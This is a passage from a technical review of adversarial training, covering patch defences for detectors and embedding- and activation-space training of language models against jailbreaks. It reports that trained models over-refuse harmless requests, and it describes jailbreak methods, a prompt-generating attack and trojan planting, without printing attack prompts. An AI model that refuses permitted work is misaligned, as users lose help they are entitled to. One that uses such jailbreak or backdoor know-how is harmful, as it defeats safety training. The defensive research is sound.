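| None | 80.97 | 28.47 | 38.87 |
| PatchZero, trained on EoT patches | 80.91 | 76.10 | 40.51 |
| REIN-EAD | 83.15 | 82.82 | 82.86 |

PatchZero learned to find noisy patches but missed the camouflage almost completely. REIN-EAD handled both equally well, so it does more than recognise PGD noise.

This is strong evidence that the defence works as a whole, but it doesn't show that OAPA is the reason. In a similar test with cars from a generative model, REIN-EAD scored 92.13 against AdvCaT. The original EAD, which predates OAPA, scored 91.34, and the undefended detector scored 28.38. So nearly all of the protection against camouflage seems to come from looking at the car from several angles. OAPA is more accurately described as not tuned to the attacks in the evaluation, since its patches still depend on the attack and the network that produced them.

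### More varied patch collections

A defender can get a wider set of patches by collecting them from many attacks on many networks. Zheng and colleagues found that defences can overfit to a narrow range of patches, and built the Adversarial Patch Defense Evaluation (APDE) dataset to provide a wider one. They ran 13 attacks against 11 object detectors and obtained 94 types of patch, including squares, circles, dogs and cartoon figures. They placed each type on 1,000 photographs, producing 94,000 images. They compare the dataset with two earlier collections, Apricot, which has 60 types on 1,011 images, and GAP, which has 25 types on 9,266 images.

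Their evaluation shows why an average over attacks can mislead. The table gives average precision for detecting people under attacks meant to hide them. The mean is over all attacks and detectors, and the minimum is the worst result among them.

| Defence | Mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| SAC | 60.88 | 20.62 |
| NAPGuard | 75.94 | 46.93 |
| NutNet | 76.53 | 55.79 |

NAPGuard and NutNet have nearly the same mean, but NutNet's worst case is almost nine points better. NAPGuard was the most accurate at locating patches, while NutNet, which searches for regions that don't fit the distribution of clean images, was only average at this. Training a model to recognise patches therefore differs somewhat from training it to withstand them.

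Many defences assume that patches contain unusually sharp detail. When these defences fail against natural-looking patches, researchers often blame the lack of such detail. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the cause is instead the data distribution, because natural-looking patches differ from those the defences were built around. Training existing defences on APDE raised their average precision by a mean of 15.09 points.

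Part of that gain may come from testing on patch types that were also used in training. Each of the 94 types has 1,000 images, and the training set has 56,400, so at least one type must appear in both training and testing. If the split was even across types, all of them do, with 600 images of each in the training set. Zheng and colleagues also report that the dataset helps against attacks absent from training, which is the more relevant result for a surrogate set.

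### What happens when the attacker starts again

Generating many patches takes a lot of computing time. Lee, Na and colleagues (2025), in *IPG*, needed 49.4 hours to make a single patch against the detector YOLOv5 the usual way, optimising it over all their available images until the loss converged. Their alternative, Incremental Patch Generation, draws a random sample of about 550 images, optimises the patch on it for 200 rounds, and saves the result. It then draws a new sample, resets the step size and continues from the same patch. Each image has the same independent chance of being included in a sample, so the samples vary in both size and content.

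This produced 25 patches in 112.55 hours, or about 4.5 hours each. They hid objects in 60.0% of cases on average, compared with 66.9% for the single patch. Lee and colleagues plotted the detector's internal responses to the patches and found that the responses to the new ones were more spread out. They take this as a sign that the set covers more of the detector's weaknesses.

They then trained the detector on 50 such patches, with equal numbers of patched and clean images. Average precision on clean images fell only slightly, from 65.8 to 65.5. The table shows how often attacks on the detector succeeded before and after this training.

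| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise patches | 52.5% | 17.8% |
| The same patches as in training | 62.1% | 16.2% |
| New patches optimised against the trained detector | 62.1% | 58.8% |

The detector learned to handle the 50 patches and partly covered objects, but a new attack worked almost as well as before. Lee and colleagues call this a significant improvement in inherent robustness, which is hard to reconcile with a drop of 3.3 percentage points. The result for familiar patches may also be inflated. On the stricter measure of average precision, the trained detector scored 75.5 on images with those patches but only 46.8 on clean ones. A patch should not make objects easier to find, so the two tests probably used different kinds of images, perhaps including some from training.

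The spread of the patches did not predict how much protection they would give. All 50 exploited weaknesses of the original detector, and once training had changed the weights, the attacker could look for new ones. PBCAT updates its patches at every step, so they keep up with the changing detector. OAPA avoids part of the problem by freezing the backbone, but an adaptive attacker can also target the parts that learn from the views, which OAPA's patches never tested.

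## Wider perturbation sets for whole images and for text

The defences described so far train on changes to one region of an image or on small changes to every pixel. But an attacker can also bend an image slightly, shift its colours, or reword a request to a language model. No single limit on pixel values or words describes all these changes well, so some researchers define the perturbation set in terms of the numbers that a neural network computes from its input.

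### A distance based on a network's activations

In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) try to cover every change to an image that people can't see. Nobody can compute that set, so they approximate it with LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), an existing measure of how different two images look.

LPIPS passes both images through an image classifier and compares their activations, the values that the classifier's units compute. At each position in a layer, the activations form a vector, which LPIPS scales to length 1. It then divides each layer's values by the square root of the number of positions, so that large layers don't dominate, and joins all the layers into one long vector φ(x). The distance between two images is

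d(x, x′) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖

and the perturbation set is a ball of radius ε around the original image:

B(x) = { x′ : d(x, x′) ≤ ε }

To check LPIPS distance against human judgement, Laidlaw and colleagues showed people about 2,800 pairs of images and asked whether the two were the same. The average distance for each type and strength of attack correlated at 0.94 with how often people noticed a difference. This supports using LPIPS to compare kinds of attack, but is weaker evidence about individual images.

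The ball leaves out most adversarial patches because people can see them. Laidlaw and colleagues describe faint pixel noise and slight warping as nearly contained in the set of invisible changes. As evidence, they show that nearly all the images vulnerable to those attacks were also vulnerable to an attack inside the ball. But the same images could be vulnerable to both even if the ball leaves out some of the perturbations that noise and warping attacks can make.

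Training minimises the worst loss over the ball, which again requires an approximate search. PGD's usual step back into the allowed set is difficult here because a whole network defines the boundary. The inner attack instead follows the gradient of

loss(x′) − λ · max(0, d(x, x′) − ε)

where the penalty is zero inside the ball and grows with distance outside it. The full version of the attack adjusts λ until it finds a harmful image within the limit. The fast version used in training skips this adjustment and the final step back into the ball, so some training images may lie slightly outside.

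### Results on attacks absent from training

The table compares this method, perceptual adversarial training, with narrower kinds of training. "All attacks" is the share of images that a network classified correctly under each of several attacks. These attacks were warping, recolouring and two kinds of pixel noise, as well as changes to JPEG compression on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Perceptual training used none of them. The "perceptual" columns give accuracy under the strongest attack inside an LPIPS ball.

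| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, all attacks | CIFAR-10, perceptual | ImageNet-100, clean | ImageNet-100, all attacks | ImageNet-100, perceptual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 89.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Noise, limit on each pixel | 86.8% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 81.7% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Noise, limit on total change | 85.0% | 4.0% | 0.3% | 75.3% | 12.3% | 0.5% |
| Worst of the tested attacks | 84.0% | 21.4% | 1.1% | Not run | Not run | Not run |
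| Perceptual, distance from the same network | 82.4% | 21.9% | 2.1% | 72.6% | 32.5% | 2.4% |
| Perceptual, distance from AlexNet | 71.6% | 27.8% | 9.8% | 75.7% | 25.5% | 1.6% |

On CIFAR-10, perceptual training did at least as well as training on all the tested attacks, in about a quarter of the time. Laidlaw and colleagues explain this by measuring how far each attack moves an image. Pixel distances differ greatly between noise, warping and recolouring, so a pixel-based ball would have to be huge to cover them all. The LPIPS distances of these attacks are similar, so a moderate-sized LPIPS ball can cover them.

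Training against the wider set lowered accuracy on both clean images and per-pixel noise. On CIFAR-10, the AlexNet version's clean accuracy was 15 points below that of a network trained on per-pixel noise. Its accuracy against that noise was 28.7%, compared with 49.0% for the other network.

In the perceptual columns, Laidlaw and colleagues' own attack reduced the accuracy of their best networks to 9.8% on CIFAR-10 and 2.4% on ImageNet-100. The networks' worst-case loss is high on almost every image, so training on the perceptual ball doesn't guarantee robustness within it. Their resistance to noise and warping has been shown only by testing those attacks, and other invisible changes can still fool them.

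### Changing the activations directly

In perceptual training, every member of the set is still an image. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, instead change the activations themselves. They split the network into an early part f and a later part g, and train it with

min over θ of Σ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(g(f(x) + δ), y)

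Real inputs can't produce every possible set of activations, so an attacker that perturbs activations during training has options that no real attacker has. Casper and colleagues hope this makes unknown failures easier to find. An input that triggers a failure may be very rare, while a small change to the activations may trigger the same internal process.

The ball is a superset of an attack only if it contains the activations that every version of the attack produces. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that the size of a perturbation to activations is hard to interpret or choose in a principled way, so it's hard to tell which attacks a given ball contains.

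Researchers compared latent training with pixel-based adversarial training on 18 image attacks that they had not used in training. They ran each kind of training at several strengths and measured the area under the curve of clean against robust accuracy. Latent training increased this area by 68% more than pixel-based training did. In text classification, its advantage was only 1.1%.

They also planted trojans, hidden triggers that make a model misbehave, and then trained on clean data to remove them. In the language model Llama-2-7B, latent training removed trojans better than embedding-based training on one dataset and worse on another. Under some settings, both methods entrenched the trojans. Training against a wider set can therefore worsen a failure that the set doesn't cover.

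### Training language models on changed embeddings

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, but attackers can often get an answer with a jailbreak, which rewords the request or adds text to it. Adversarial training against jailbreaks takes a lot of computation because text is made of tokens (words or parts of words), which an attacker can't change by a small amount. A typical search instead tries hundreds of token substitutions at each step and keeps the best.

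A model's first operation is to look up a vector for each token, called its embedding. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, run the attack on these vectors, where gradients work as they do for pixels. A prompt with tokens v₁, …, vₙ becomes

E(v₁) + δ₁, …, E(vₙ) + δₙ with ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε for every i

Each training example has a harmful request x, a harmful reply ŷ and a safe reply y. The attack takes ten gradient steps to find the δ that makes ŷ more likely. The method, continuous adversarial training (CAT), then minimises

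L = log f(ŷ | x + δ) − log f(y | x + δ) − log f(y_u | x_u)

where f gives the model's probability for a reply. The first two terms make the harmful reply less likely and the safe one more likely. The third uses ordinary questions x_u and answers y_u, because without it the model may learn to refuse everything.

A second method, CAPO, needs no ordinary questions. It takes the log of the ratio of the safe reply's probability to the harmful reply's, measures how much this has risen from its value before training, and penalises the squared difference between that rise and 1/(2β). With β = 0.25 the target rise is 2, so training aims to multiply the ratio by e², or about 7.4. Going past the target raises the loss, which helps keep the model close to its original behaviour.

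For one training example, CAT and CAPO need 20 passes through the model. R2D2, an earlier method that searches for harmful suffixes made of real tokens, needs 2,570. Xhonneux and colleagues report that R2D2's whole training run used 299 times as many passes as CAPO's, partly because R2D2 ran for more steps with larger batches. The 128.5-fold saving per example is a fairer measure of what the continuous attack contributes.

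The training transferred to attacks made of real text, but unevenly. On Mistral-7B, CAT lowered the success rate of a suffix search from 87.5% to 17.5%, but it lowered the rate only from 90% to 77.5% for an attack in which another language model keeps rewriting the request. CAPO did better on the small model Phi-3, where it reduced the success rates of three attacks from between 12.5% and 40% to zero. Each figure comes from 40 requests.

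### Does the ball contain other prompts?

Every sequence of n tokens corresponds to a point in the space of embeddings, so with no limit on δ, the perturbation set would include every prompt of the same length as the original. It would not include longer prompts, because a suffix of m tokens adds m vectors, and perturbing the original n vectors can't add more. Strictly speaking, CAT's set around a request therefore contains no suffix attack on that request at any radius.

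With a small radius, the set of allowed perturbations around a prompt's embeddings probably contains hardly any other prompts. Xhonneux and colleagues set the radius, ε, relative to the average length of a model's embeddings, using 0.05 for Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B and 0.075 for Zephyr-7B. For CAT on Gemma and Phi-3, the main text gives 0.1 but the appendix gives 0.3.

A calculation that is not in their paper shows how small these values are. If two token embeddings have average length and are at right angles, the distance between them is 1.41 times that length, or 28 times a radius of 0.05. For two embeddings of average length to lie within 0.05 of each other, the angle between them must be less than 3°. For a radius of 0.3, it must be about 17° or less. Xhonneux and colleagues don't report distances between tokens, so some near-duplicates may fall inside the ball, but it can't contain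 a real rewording of the request unless every replaced token is this close to its replacement.

*MixAT* (2025) notes that most changed embeddings match no valid text. This is true of a ball of any size around the prompt's embeddings, because a vocabulary has finitely many tokens. The more serious problem with a small ball is that it may contain no text except the original prompt.

Making the ball larger creates a different problem. When Xhonneux and colleagues removed the limit on δ, the attack broke every model they tested, including the adversarially trained ones. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) sets the radius to infinity in training but limits the number of attack steps. The formal set then includes every prompt of the same length, but the search explores only a small part of it.

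It's also unclear how the radius affects the trained model. Xhonneux and colleagues write that a larger radius makes a model more robust and less useful, but they report the opposite in their appendix. As the radius grew from 0.0125 to 0.1, the suffix attack became easier, and accuracy on a test of general knowledge rose from 0 to about 39%.

### Why training on the ball might still help

Training on perturbed embeddings can protect against text attacks, even when the perturbation set doesn't include them, if both exploit the same weakness inside the model. Casper and colleagues reason similarly about activations. For example, if a suffix and a small change to the embeddings both work by weakening the signal that leads to a refusal, strengthening that signal would help against both.

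The experiments give this some support. When Xhonneux and colleagues ran the same fine-tuning without an attack, the success rate of suffix attacks changed by at most 2.5 points, so the perturbations matter. They also found a correlation of 0.99 between models' resistance to continuous attacks and their resistance to suffix attacks. But the reported p-value of 0.0075 implies that they calculated this correlation from only four models, all versions of Gemma.

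Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, offer a mathematical explanation. They study a simplified transformer that predicts a number from N worked examples in its prompt, while an attacker changes the last M examples by up to ρ each. After training with a radius of ε in the embedding space, the error under attack satisfies

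error ≤ O( (1 + Mρ²/N²) · Σσᵢ⁴ / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴) ) + O(1)

The σᵢ are the singular values of the embedding matrix, which measure how much it stretches inputs in different directions. Since ε is in the denominator, a larger training radius lowers the bound, even if the ball doesn't contain the attack.

Fu and Wang go too far in writing that this clearly explains why the method works on language models. A lower upper bound doesn't prove a lower error, and the singular values may themselves change with ε. The effect may also be tiny, because ε is 0.05 in their experiments and 0.05⁴ is about 0.000006, which would hardly change the bound unless the smallest singular value were also very small. The theorem does show that a perturbation set could help in some way other than containment.

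### Combining rewordings with continuous changes

If a ball around one prompt contains no other prompts, a defender can place balls around several. *MixAT* does this with the set

N(x) = { x′ + δ : x′ ∈ R(x), ‖δ‖ ≤ ε }

where R(x) is a collection of persuasive rewordings of the request. In half of the training batches, the continuous attack starts from a rewording, and in the other half from the original request. Unlike the mixed losses in certified training, which combine an attack with a bound, both parts here are attacks, so neither provides a guarantee.

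The next table gives results from *MixAT* for two models. "Any attack" is the share of 40 harmful requests for which at least one tested attack succeeded. "Harmless answered" is the share of requests the model answered out of 250 harmless ones from XSTest, a benchmark built to detect unnecessary refusals.

| Training | Zephyr-7B, any attack | Zephyr-7B, harmless answered | Llama-3-8B, any attack | Llama-3-8B, harmless answered |
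|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0% | 98.8% | 90.0% | 98.0% |
| Changed embeddings (CAT) | 67.5% | 50.0% | 82.5% | 48.4% |
| Changed activations | 97.5% | 93.2% | 67.5% | 84.4% |
| Rewordings only | 77.5% | 94.0% | 70.0% | 84.4% |
| Rewordings and CAT, separately | 22.5% | 47.2% | 37.5% | 32.8% |
| MixAT | 15.0% | 74.0% | 25.0% | 40.0% |
| MixAT with some suffixes | 7.5% | 56.4% | 15.0% | 47.6% |

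The version trained on changed activations follows *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024), which adapts the latent method so that the perturbations push the model towards particular harmful replies. A released Llama-3-8B model of this type did better than the retrained one in the table. At least one attack succeeded on 40% of harmful requests, and the model answered 63.6% of harmless ones.

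Combining rewordings with continuous changes worked much better than using either alone. On Zephyr-7B, training on rewordings alone lowered the success rate of a rewording attack to 2.5%, but a suffix search still succeeded 55% of the time. With MixAT, which combines the two, the rates were 0% and 12.5%. Adding the continuous change to a rewording also worked better than training on the two separately, which suggests that the space around each rewording matters.

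MixAT is also cheap. Training Zephyr-7B with it cost an estimated $11, compared with $20 for CAT, mainly because MixAT took fewer steps. Including searched suffixes in 10% of the training data raised MixAT's cost to $80, still less than the $192 for R2D2.

The attacks have to be updated as the model changes during training. When the attacks came from the original model and stayed fixed, the "any attack" rate on Llama-3-8B rose from 25% to 52.5%. Training an object detector on a fixed set of patches had a similar weakness.

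*MixAT* claims the best balance between robustness and usefulness, but its results on harmless requests support this for only two of the four models in its main comparison. Zephyr-7B and Qwen2.5-32B, the largest model, answered more of these requests after training with MixAT than with CAT (47.2% versus 42.0% for Qwen2.5-32B). Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-14B answered fewer with MixAT (40.4% versus 52.4% for Qwen2.5-14B).

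### A new attack and a wider collection of prompts

In 2026, Hu and colleagues tested these methods with an attack that none of them had used in training. The attack uses a diffusion language model, which can fill in missing text anywhere in a document. Given a harmful reply, the model writes prompts that would naturally come before it. These prompts read like ordinary language and often work on several models.

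Hu and colleagues also train on such prompts. Their method, distributional adversarial training (DAT), generates 1,000 prompts for each harmful behaviour, keeps the 16 that work best, and runs the continuous attack on each. The table shows results on Llama-3-8B for 100 harmful behaviours. The second column gives the highest success rate among four older attacks.

| Training | Best older attack | Generated prompts | Any attack | Harmless answered |
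|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 98% | 100% | 66.0% |
| CAT | 13% | 88% | 88% | 46.4% |
| Changed activations | 15% | 94% | 94% | 44.4% |
| MixAT with suffixes | 4% | 77% | 77% | 45.6% |
| Generated prompts only | 88% | 23% | 88% | 53.6% |
| DAT | 8% | 32% | 36% | 46.4% |

MixAT had looked almost secure because the older attacks succeeded at most 4% of the time, but the new one succeeded 77% of the time, and 75% on Qwen2.5-14B. None of these perturbation sets covered the ways a person might naturally phrase a harmful request.

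DAT's advantage is partly due to the choice of test. Its training prompts came from the same kind of generator that produced the new attack, and the other methods' training prompts did not. MixAT did slightly better than DAT against the older attacks. A fair test of DAT's coverage would need another attack that is new to all the methods.

The row for generated prompts alone shows that the continuous attack still matters. Without it, the model resisted generated prompts, but an attack that tries many random variations of a request succeeded 88% of the time. More samples also improved coverage of natural prompts. In a separate experiment, increasing the number of generated prompts per behaviour from one to 16 lowered the new attack's success rate from 54% to 22%.

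Hu and colleagues prove that if the generator imitates real harmful prompts closely enough, the average loss over its prompts is close to the average over real ones. This helps estimate how a model handles typical requests, but it doesn't limit the loss on a rare prompt that an attacker finds.

### The cost in helpfulness

Training on a wider set of harmful prompts can teach a model to refuse harmless ones. In Xhonneux and colleagues' experiments, the safe reply was always the same short refusal and most harmful requests were direct commands, so a model could lower its loss by refusing anything phrased as a command. R2D2 refused "Tell me a story" but answered the same request when it began with "Could you please". It answered only 42.5% of 40 harmless requests written in the style of the harmful ones.

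Standard tests can miss a model's tendency to refuse harmless questions, because many multiple-choice benchmarks leave out the chat template, the formatting that marks a message as coming from a user. Xhonneux and colleagues included the template and asked each model 5,700 general-knowledge questions. The original Zephyr-7B refused none, the version trained on perturbed embeddings refused 217, and R2D2 refused 308.

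The quality of answers can fall much further than these counts suggest. Fu and Wang had a language model compare answers from six CAT-trained models with those of an older reference model. After training, each model's win rate fell by 14 to 75 percentage points. Mistral-7B had the largest drop, from 91.0% to 15.8%.

The proposed method, ER-CAT, adds a penalty that makes the singular values of the embedding matrix more equal. It raised Mistral-7B's win rate to 29.1% and Vicuna-7B's from 36.7% to 65.1%, but protected somewhat less well against several attacks. On Llama-3.1-8B, it lowered the win rate from 45.7% to 29.7% without a consistent gain in robustness. ER-CAT also gives the adversarial loss a weight of 0.1, compared with 0.5 in CAT, so the improvements may come partly from weaker adversarial training.

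Putting more weight on the hardest examples can have the same cost. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, replace the average loss over training examples with

τ · log E[ exp(L/τ) ]

plus a term that helps set τ. If two examples have losses of 0 and 4, the average is 2. The formula gives 2.2 for τ = 10 and 3.3 for τ = 1, so a smaller τ moves the objective closer to the worst example. The perturbation set around each prompt stays the same.

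On Mistral-7B, this lowered the average success rate of four attacks from 44.1% to 20.6% for CAPO and from 10% to about 5.6% for CAT. On Llama-3-8B, one version lowered the rate to 0%, but it answered only 65% of harmless requests. A second version kept CAT's usefulness and lowered the attack success rate from 6.25% to 4.5%.

*Adversarial Self-Distillation* (2026) points out that a model that always opens with a refusal will seem perfectly safe in ordinary tests, even if it has never learned to recover after starting an unsafe answer. Each new token depends on the reply so far as well as on the prompt, so a perturbation set that covers only prompts misses this kind of failure.
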